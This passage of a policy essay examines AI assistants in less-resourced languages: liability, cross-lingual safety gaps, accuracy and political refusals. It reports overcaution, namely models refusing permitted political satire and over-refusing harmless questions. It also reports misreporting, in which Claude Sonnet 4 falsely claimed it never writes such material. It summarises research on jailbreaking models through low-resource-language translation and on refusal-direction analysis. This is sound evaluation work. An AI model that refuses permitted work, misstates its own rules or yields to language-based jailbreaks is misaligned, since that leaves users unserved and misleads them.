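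In protecting Facebook, the Ninth Circuit stressed that the company gave users something like blank text boxes and that the users supplied the essential content. With an assistant, the user supplies a question and the model supplies the essential content, so the court's reasoning also suggests that Section 230 would not protect the answer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not cover such text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that year that a machine that writes poetry or opinions goes beyond selecting other people's content, and so falls outside the law's protection.

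Defenders of immunity, including the lawyer Jess Miers, reply that a model produces nothing without a prompt and that its output derives from text other people wrote. They compare it to a search engine, which courts have protected even when it extracts and rearranges pages. They see the model as a neutral tool that users can put to good or bad purposes. They also warn that companies would restrict their products if they could be sued over any false sentence. Companies might then withdraw first from languages that bring in little money and are expensive to test, leaving speakers of Amharic or Burmese with no assistant instead of a safer one.

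The comparison with search is strongest when an assistant quotes a page word for word. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a feverish child, and the assistant accurately quotes a website that gives a dangerous dose. The company behind the assistant can fairly argue that it only passed on the website's error. But if the site gives the right dose and the assistant changes the number while translating it into Amharic, the error comes from the model, not from the website or the parent. Immunity seems hard to justify in that case, though the company might still argue that its translation tool treats every text alike.

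Many answers fall between these two, because an assistant may merge several pages and add a sentence that none of them contains. A court would then have to decide who supplied the harmful part. If the company keeps logs of the retrieved pages, they could often settle this.

Losing immunity would not make a company liable for every mistake. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds, without relying on Section 230, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it and Walters had suffered no damage. The same defence might be weaker in a gateway market, because someone who depends on one assistant and can't afford to check its answers is more likely to believe a false one.

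Causation would also be easier to examine in some cases. A company's logs can record exactly what its assistant told the parent and when, whereas nobody has established whether Meareg's killers saw the posts about him. If an assistant instead gave thousands of people a false account of a minority, and some of them later joined an attack, the victims would face much the same problem as the Rohingya in proving that the answers, and not the army, the neighbours or older hatreds, caused the harm.

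## Are AI models less safe in less-resourced languages?

AI models are usually less safe in less-resourced languages, although the gap varies a good deal in size with the model, the language and the test. The best evidence comes from small or older models. Few public results show how the newest commercial assistants handle dangerous questions in languages such as Hausa or Amharic, whose speakers may have few alternatives to a free assistant.

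### How safety training works

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, much of it in English. At that stage the model will answer a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as one for a recipe, so the developer trains it further to change how it behaves. In one common method, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the chosen one. Testers also try to provoke harmful answers to find out what further training the model needs.

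Most of the examples in safety training are in English. Developers rely on the effect carrying over to other languages, and to some extent it does, because a model tends to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. If it has learned to decline a dangerous request in English, its representation of the French version will usually be similar enough that it declines that too. A model that has read little Hausa represents Hausa less accurately, so its representation of a Hausa request is less similar to that of the English version.

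*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably across languages. It cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that safety training mainly helped in languages with plenty of text in the first stage of training. Adding safety examples in Hausa may therefore achieve little if that first stage included hardly any Hausa text.

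Adapting a model to a new language can also weaken its safety. According to the review, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that this can happen even when the new training text is entirely harmless. A local company that adapts a free model to its customers' language could make the model more fluent but less safe.

AI safety researchers have also concentrated on English. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) examined nearly 300 AI safety publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. Even widely used languages besides English got very little attention.

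### How a model splits text into tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed list. The developer builds this list from sample text, giving common sequences a token of their own. The English word "medicine" is usually a single token.

A language that was rare in the sample text gets few tokens of its own, so its words break into many small pieces. Some systems fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Latin letter takes one byte, but a character in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes three. The Amharic word for medicine, መድኃኒት, has five characters, so at worst it takes 15 tokens, one for each byte. Newer token lists usually split such words into fewer tokens, but Amharic still tends to need more tokens than English for the same content.

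This raises costs because companies that buy access to a model generally pay by the token. Answers also take longer because the model writes one token at a time, and a long conversation more quickly reaches the limit of what the model can take into account. A company that offers a free assistant may therefore pay the most to serve the users who bring in the least revenue.

Splitting words into fragments can also reduce quality, because the model has to work out a word's meaning from pieces it has rarely seen together. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this makes refusals less reliable, particularly in rare scripts and in languages where words take many endings.

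### A request can be understood and still not refused

A model may understand a harmful request in Swahili and still answer it, because the request does not trigger the refusal behaviour learned in safety training. Researchers investigate this by examining the numbers the model computes as it processes the request.

At each stage of processing, or layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Researchers average the points for harmful English requests and, separately, for harmless ones. They call the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful average the refusal direction. Pushing the model's internal state along this arrow makes the model more likely to refuse.

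*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations, computed in one language also controls refusals in others, provided the model reliably refuses harmful requests in the first language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from languages in which the model refuses at least fairly reliably worked broadly, but those from the languages with the weakest safety did not work in any other language. Models therefore seem to have a partly shared refusal mechanism, which a direction computed in English can control in many languages.

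Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, investigated whether harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili activate this mechanism on their own. They machine-translated prompts from an existing English collection, and native speakers corrected the translations. The native speakers then wrote a second version of each prompt, adapted to local culture and ways of speaking. For each language, the researchers computed an arrow from harmless to harmful requests and measured how much of the English arrow it retained:

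retained share = 100 × (E · L) / (E · E)

E is the English arrow, L is the arrow for the other language, and the dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two arrows point the same way. A score of 100% would mean that harmful requests move the model as far towards refusal in Hausa as in English. A score of zero means they don't move it towards refusal, and a negative score means they move it away from refusal. The table shows the results at the 16th layer for the literal translations.

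| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English signal. Results for the locally adapted and literal prompts never differed by more than about three percentage points, so the language seems to have mattered more than the local wording.

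Native speakers also read the models' answers. Mistral evidently understood one harmful request, because it complied in coherent Swahili. Other answers showed little understanding. Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered Twi prompts in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, inserted Bible verses. Amharic answers often repeated the question or contained corrupted script, which Oppong and colleagues attribute to how the models split Amharic text.

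The study estimated the average chance that a model would begin with a standard refusal at about 1%. This probably exaggerates the problem, because a model can decline in words that weren't on the researchers' list, or in the wrong language. The arrows are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that similarity between two languages' arrows doesn't straightforwardly predict whether refusals transfer. All the models were small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Oppong and colleagues make a good case for how safety fails in small models, but we can't tell from their results how often it fails in a leading commercial assistant.

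### How often models give unsafe answers

A more direct measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled the answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. Most models refused less often in the two Nigerian languages than in English, and unsafe answers were more common. In Pidgin, prompts that invited cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the models' safety training.

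The comprehension labels showed that much of what looked like safe behaviour in Yoruba was a failure to understand the question. If someone asks for instructions to make a weapon and the model replies with an irrelevant paragraph, the answer counts as harmless, but it doesn't show that a model with better Yoruba would refuse. Improving a model's Yoruba without improving its safety training could therefore raise its rate of unsafe responses.

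*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the models' rules. People checked the results in every language and overruled an AI judge where they disagreed with it. The share of acceptable answers exceeded 80% for one model and 60% for the other, and every language came within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were slightly weaker than in English even in Mandarin and Japanese.

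The two studies are compatible. The institutes' lower-resourced languages included Swahili and Telugu, for which models generally have more training text than for Yoruba. Some of their prompts were also harmless, so a model could answer them acceptably without any safety training. But the institutes ran most tests only once and had few annotators for most languages, so the 10–15% is a rough estimate. There was a similar gap in a separate test, S-Eval, where safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili, according to Mustafa and Wu.

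The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully predict how safe a model will be in that language. *LinguaSafe* (2025), which tested 12 languages, found that safety and helpfulness varied significantly even between languages with similar resources. A model's good safety results in Swahili are therefore only weak evidence that it is safe in Hausa.

Many studies use another AI model to judge the answers because human judges are slow and expensive. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o and warns that this judge may miss nuanced or culturally specific harms. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used Gemini to rate answers in Hausa separately for safety, helpfulness and quality. Separate ratings help distinguish a sensible refusal from nonsense, but only if Gemini is proficient in Hausa. Oppong and colleagues did not use an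 AI judge because they considered it unreliable for the languages they studied.

### Welo Data's test of 79 languages

The most alarming figures come from Welo Data, a company that tests AI models for their developers and so benefits if developers worry about other languages. For *Global Security Blind Spots*, the company gave models harmful prompts in 79 languages. Welo Data (2025) announced that unsafe answers in the hate and discrimination category rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. The rise was greatest in the Nilo-Saharan family and the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Twi and Swahili. Some models remained fairly consistent across languages, while others became much less safe.

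Welo Data also says that unsafe response rates were four to five times higher in low-resource languages than in English. Its public leaderboard covers nine models and 51 languages. The company selected 50 prompts that maximised the gap between English and low-resource languages, and prioritised languages where the gap was largest. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes the leaderboard's average gap larger than the gap for a typical prompt or language.

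The English comparison is also imprecise because it uses only 50 answers per model. If five of them were unsafe, the rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. An unsafe response rate of 45% in low-resource languages could then be about two to ten times the English rate. The low-resource figure uses 1,750 answers per model, but it is less precise than it would be with 1,750 fully independent answers, because they all respond to the same 50 prompts in 35 languages.

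Google's software translated the prompts into each language and the answers back into English, and an automated judge then labelled the translated answers safe or unsafe. A mistranslation could make a harmful answer look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful. The company counts Amharic, Hausa and Swahili as medium-resource languages, while Oppong and colleagues call them low-resource, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

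Welo Data's evidence is enough to show that some models have serious weaknesses in some languages. The claim that the danger is four to five times greater needs a test with ordinary prompts, more English answers and native speakers as judges.

### Signs that the gap is narrowing

Lemofouet and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 found harmful requests could succeed against GPT-4 up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with below 15% in well-resourced ones. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that translation alone into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu mostly failed to make harmful requests succeed against commercial models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku generation.

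Developers also have ways to reduce the gap. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a separate safety filter trained on prompts in nine languages, mostly Southeast Asian. It blocked harmful content 48% more successfully than LlamaGuard, an existing filter designed mainly for English. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, so improving safety in a language need not require an enormous amount of text.

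Another option is to translate a message into English before checking it. A 2025 study cited in the review found that this method detects toxic messages better than multilingual filters do in most low-resource languages. Translation can still lose the meaning of a local insult or threat, as Facebook's system did in Myanmar. Researchers have tested few of these methods thoroughly in African languages, and according to the review, gains are likely to be small where a model was trained on little text in the language.

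Most of the published results describe models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and the version of Mistral Large that the institutes tested. Their unsafe response rates are not figures for the December 2026 versions of ChatGPT or Claude. But companies can still download the open models in that list and run them cheaply, so an operator with a small budget could be offering one to customers today. A free assistant may also use a smaller model than the one in its developer's published tests.

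### Deliberate misuse and harm to ordinary users

Most of these tests use requests that a model should refuse, so they mainly measure the risk of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a crime can choose whichever language works best, so a weakness in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. Developers therefore have a reason to fix such weaknesses even in languages where they have few customers.

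Ordinary users usually aren't asking for anything forbidden, and those who speak only one language can't switch to a safer one. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse, who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for humans. The study gives examples but doesn't measure how common such answers are. Refusal training would not have prevented them, because it is reasonable to ask whether a product is safe.

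In a 2024 study, Deng and colleagues distinguished between users who seek harmful content and those who come across it unintentionally. According to the review, harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in well-resourced ones. Their study also used models that are now outdated. Many Africans mix languages in everyday conversation, which adds to the risk for ordinary users because models' safety training is less effective on mixed text.

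Someone who tells an assistant about suicidal thoughts needs a reply that recognises the danger and suggests help they can reach. A flat refusal or an irrelevant reply would be a poor answer, but a test that counts only harmful content would score both as safe. The institutes' joint test found nonsense and invented content more often in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues report that in Kiswahili, Telugu and some other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions.

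Making a model refuse more often could reduce misuse but also make the model less useful to ordinary users. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless questions a model declines to answer. A parent asking how much medicine a feverish child can take should get an answer, even though the same drug is dangerous in large amounts. A low unsafe response rate in Yoruba is reassuring only if the model also understands and answers such questions.

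### What system cards report by language

A system card is a developer's report on the safety and performance of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes tests of harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these is a low-resource language by the usual standards, and some have hundreds of millions of speakers. Anthropic has since replaced the model with version 5.2.

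Without special instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests made in a single message. On Anthropic's website, where the model has standing instructions for handling such requests, the figure rose to 99.53%. It refused none of the harmless requests without those instructions and 0.34% with them. These are strong results, but each figure combines seven languages. If every language had the same number of prompts, one language could score 70% while the other six averaged almost 99%, and the overall figure would still be 94.67%.

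Such a large difference is unlikely among these seven languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview model, reports minimal differences between the languages tested. This is good evidence that safety training can work about equally well in several major languages, but weak evidence about Hausa or Amharic, where the problems with training text and tokens are much greater.

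Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's general knowledge in 42 languages, including low-resource ones such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and the model averaged 94.0%. That average can hide poor scores in individual languages, and answering exam questions correctly is different from responding safely to someone in danger. Anthropic could presumably test safety in Yoruba too, although it would need native speakers to check the prompts and answers.

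OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its main results on harmful requests by type of harm, such as self-harm or violence, rather than by language. It also gives separate results for users under 18. OpenAI describes the model as safer than its predecessor and less likely to refuse harmless requests, but overall results could improve with little or no progress in a language that few of the test conversations use. The company clearly wants users beyond the major languages, since it also published its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, in Swahili.

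The effect of Anthropic's instructions also matters for operators and other companies that put Claude in their own apps. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without instructions and 94% on Anthropic's website. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be chance. Neither figure includes the effect of the monitoring and other safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Grameenphone, the Bangladeshi operator that offers Claude in its app, would need good safety instructions of its own to match the website. It would also have to test them in Bengali, which is not one of Anthropic's seven languages.

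## How accurate and how open are the answers people get?

In recent tests, the best AI assistants correctly answered more than nine out of ten factual questions about the day's news. They did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question contained a small mistake. On average, models were less willing to write criticism of repressive governments than of democratic ones. Few tests cover health and election questions in African languages, and most of those are small.

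### News

Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources and context. They also checked whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether the assistant had added opinions missing from its sources.

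The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones. Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, while 31% had significant problems with sources. An entirely true answer could count towards the 45% if it linked to the wrong page or to none. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant had them in more than 24%. The journalists had asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, and Gemini's answers often claimed to use that reporting without linking to any of it. Ordinary users seldom make that request, so the test may overstate how often they get badly sourced answers.

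The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns against reading this as a ranking of languages, because each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers and some journalists may have been stricter than others. None of the 14 languages in the study was African or South Asian.

The EBU was still citing these results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but assistants had probably improved by then. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025.

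Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, used a simpler definition of an error. In February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day. Each question had one right answer, such as a date or a figure in the story. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for the BBC's English, Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish services, but only 79.3% for its Hindi service, where all six chatbots did worst.

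When tested on news questions in Hindi, chatbots could read the language well enough but often failed to find the right page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi story put it at 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put it at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The test counts this as an error, although the two sources may have counted differently. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and many news sites, so the problem is probably worse in Hausa or Amharic, which have much less online journalism.

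These results are closer to a best case than to everyday use. When the researchers removed the answer options from a sample of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16–17 percentage points. When they added a small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution, to some questions about American and Canadian news, accuracy among the four leading models tested this way fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. People who half-remember a story or have heard a rumour are likely to ask this kind of question.

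### Health

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis and put them to six models in English and Hausa. In one question, a patient who feels well after two months of tuberculosis treatment asks whether to stop. Nigeria's guidelines require six months, and stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against the national guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one.

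Five of the models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, about the score for answering every question with nonsense. The researchers classed 5% of these models' English answers as harmful, compared with between 25% and 38% of their Hausa answers, depending on how the researchers treated evasive or unintelligible replies. Two of the five had extra medical training, which didn't help them in Hausa.

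The sixth model, a leading one from Google's Gemini family, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa and gave no harmful answers. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem is small models, not Hausa. They may be right, but they have little evidence for this. The study's 128 answers include 24 from each of the other five models but only eight from Gemini, because service errors interrupted the test. The published averages suggest that all eight were about tuberculosis. Even if a quarter of Gemini's Hausa health answers were harmful, it would have about a one in three chance of giving four harmless ones in a row.

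The results for the small models are more solid, and they matter to any operator or clinic that wants a cheap assistant.

Web search should help if the software finds the right page. *AfrIFact* (2026) measured how well search models find relevant health documents in English and ten African languages. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant documents always come first, the best model scored 0.629 in English and averaged 0.424 in the African languages. Its lowest score was 0.313, in Yoruba.

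Larger medical tests tend to resemble exams. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) covers 56 models and includes multiple-choice questions in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Models don't always do worse outside English. On one test for invented information in *CLINIC* (2025), a set of health tests in 15 languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% in English and 99% in Arabic. A reversal this large may come from how the researchers built the test, but it is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

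### Elections

The clearest African-language evidence on elections comes from Senegal. *AI and Elections* (2025), by the African civic group AfricTivistes, describes a test in which the group and Democracy Reporting International asked five chatbots 14 questions, in French and Wolof, about the legislative election of November 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude did relatively well. Copilot and Gemini often gave incomplete, vague or outdated answers, and GPT-4o mini made frequent errors. The groups ran the test in April 2025 on models that are now old, and 14 questions are too few for a reliable error rate. Comparable tests in South Asian languages are even harder to find.

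In a much larger test, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For Grok the figure was nearly 52% (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). Forum AI also announced that 90% of the election answers failed in some way, but this figure, like the EBU's 45%, combines factual errors with bias and poor choice of sources. Even the 36% isn't comparable with the error rates in Suzgun and colleagues' study, because a long answer has many more chances to contain a mistake than a choice among five options.

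For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a milder pattern. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied to all of them. Treating a local rule as national could also mislead people in India, where many rules differ between states.

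### Criticising governments

In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical verses about national leaders and institutions. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compares five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

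Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles all five times researchers asked, but never wrote one against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's president. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it doesn't write such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai king and cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

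When the researchers asked for an opinion on a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both the restrictive countries and the others. But when they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. Their explanations mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the other countries, so concern for the user's safety probably accounts for part of the difference.

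The Board calculated that the odds of a model refusing to write critical material were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, but because this estimate rests on ten places, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27. Taiwan, a democracy, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Some figures for individual models also conflict. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but according to a table, it refused a quarter of those about Taiwan.

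The researchers asked their questions only in English and tested the underlying models without the instructions and filters of a consumer app, so a Vodafone customer asking ChatGPT about Turkey's president in Turkish might get more refusals or fewer. If an assistant refuses to write a flyer, people can still write it themselves. It would be more serious if a main information gateway withheld facts about a government, but the Board's questions did not test for this.

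In August 2026, news sites reported warnings from African specialists about inconsistent chatbot answers on African politics (e.g. Whitehead, 2026, *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust*). The specialists were responding to the Oversight Board's results, which cover no African country, rather than to a second study (ITWeb Africa, *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*). It is still an open question whether assistants avoid criticising the governments of Ethiopia or Zimbabwe, for instance.

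### Why models treat governments differently

Training data can produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. If a government controls the press, much of the text in the country's language repeats the official view, and a model trained on it may do the same. American researchers found signs of this in a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to an Associated Press story, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026).

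Web search can have a similar effect. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. For African politics, the problem may be that there is too little text of any kind. Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist, told ITWeb Africa that far less material exists online about Ethiopia's Tigray conflict than about comparable Western events.

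Local law is the clearest explanation for why Chinese companies' chatbots defer to their government. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Western companies may defer to governments because they fear losing access to a market. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months in 2021, as compliance specialist Testimony Akinkunmi told ITWeb Africa. But nobody has shown that a Western company made its model more deferential for this reason.

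The refusals could also be a side effect of training models to avoid harm. Someone who writes a flyer against the Thai king could go to prison, and Claude Opus 4 listed risk to individuals among its reasons for refusing such requests. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and the Oversight Board could not tell which of these causes mattered most.

The companies have offered little explanation. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the Associated Press asked several of them about the study and got no immediate replies. Anthropic's published aim is for Claude to be "politically even-handed", while Elon Musk's xAI wants to give users as much control as possible. Neither principle would justify writing flyers about one country's leader but refusing to write them about another's. Meta and Google publish figures on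 government requests to remove posts or search results, but the Board found it unclear how AI companies handle similar demands.

### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 million people each ask an assistant one health question a month and 2% of the answers are wrong. That makes 100,000 wrong answers a month. If the same people were split among five equally accurate services, there would still be 100,000 wrong answers a month on average.

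The number of services matters when many people ask the same question, as they might in an epidemic. Suppose all 5 million people ask whether a new vaccine is safe during pregnancy, and each service gives all its users the same answer. The table shows the probability that a given number of people are misled, assuming the five services make mistakes independently.

| People with the wrong answer | One service | Five independent services |
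|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90.4% |
| 1 million | 0% | 9.2% |
| 2 million | 0% | 0.4% |
| 3 or 4 million | 0% | 0.008% |
| All 5 million | 2% | 0.0000003% |

With five services, somebody is more likely to get a wrong answer, but the chance that everybody does is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 300 million. In nearly every other case, the people who got a wrong answer know others who got the right one and have a chance of learning about the mistake.

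AI models are not independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text and they search the same web. Suppose a quarter of each service's errors have a common cause, such as a wrong figure on a page that all five consult. Then all 5 million people get the wrong answer to about one question in 200. That is less often than the one in 50 with a single service, but far more often than the one in 300 million if errors were independent.

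Some evidence suggests that different chatbots' errors have common causes. All six chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' study did worst in Hindi, and English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited sites for every region. But the chatbots drew on noticeably different sets of sources. No published study seems to have measured how often leading assistants give the same wrong answer to questions in less-resourced languages. Suzgun and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could count how often two chatbots chose the same wrong option in Hindi.

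The example overstates the danger of a single service in one respect, since an assistant may answer the same question differently for different users. A single service also has the advantage that the company can correct an error for everybody once it learns of it.

### What people would use instead

An error rate alone doesn't show whether people would be better off without the assistant. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes one of the few direct comparisons, in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian claims to six chatbots and four search engines. One question, reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the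 falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

This seems to conflict with the steep fall in accuracy that Suzgun and colleagues found when a question contained a falsehood. The results probably differ because journalists had already investigated many of the propaganda claims, so a chatbot could find their corrections. Nobody publishes a correction of a small detail that researchers have just made up. A false rumour in a small Ethiopian town is more like the made-up detail, since there may be no report online that contradicts it.

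AI systems can also decline to answer rather than risk a wrong answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that in August 2024 ten leading AI tools declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims and repeated the falsehood in 18% of cases. A year later they declined none and repeated the falsehood in 35%. The share of remaining answers, which presumably rejected the false claim, rose from 51% to 65%, so users got more correct answers as well as more false ones. That may be a good trade for someone who can check the answers, but not for a prepaid customer who can't afford to check them.

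In the health example, if people would otherwise have asked neighbours and market traders who were wrong 6% of the time, the assistant would prevent 200,000 wrong answers a month. If they would have asked a nurse who was wrong 1% of the time, it would add 50,000. None of the health studies described here compared a model with the nurses, pharmacists or radio programmes that Hausa speakers rely on. The small offline models gave so many harmful answers in Hausa that many people would probably be better off with no answer, but a leading online model could well be an improvement for someone who lives far from a clinic.

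Alternatives to an assistant can also get worse as people come to depend on it. News executives expect traffic from Google Search to fall by 43% over three years, according to a Reuters Institute survey that Stanford HAI cites. If local newsrooms close as a result, the assistant will look better by comparison but have less reporting to draw on.

An assistant that is on average more accurate than people's neighbours could still mislead more people at once. But neighbours also get information from one another, so they can repeat the same error. In Mandalay in 2014, a false rumour spread from person to person as well as through Facebook.

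## Why would a company owe more for being the main source?

Any company that offers an AI assistant should take care not to hurt its users, whether it has a thousand of them or 50 million. The case for a special obligation needs a stronger claim, that a company owes people more when its product is their main source of information. One can set out the argument as four premises about the company's position and a moral principle:

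1. People who rely on the assistant can't easily leave it or check its answers.
2. The company sought this position, by arranging free data or by placing the assistant where people meet it first.
3. An error in the assistant can reach all its users at once.
4. Since Myanmar, companies can foresee serious harm when a service spreads in a language that hardly any of their staff can read.
5. A company that knowingly leads people to rely on it should take more care the worse the possible harm is and the less those people can do to protect themselves.

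The company therefore owes these people more testing, wider language coverage and better ways to complain than it would owe customers who could go elsewhere.

### How well the premises hold up

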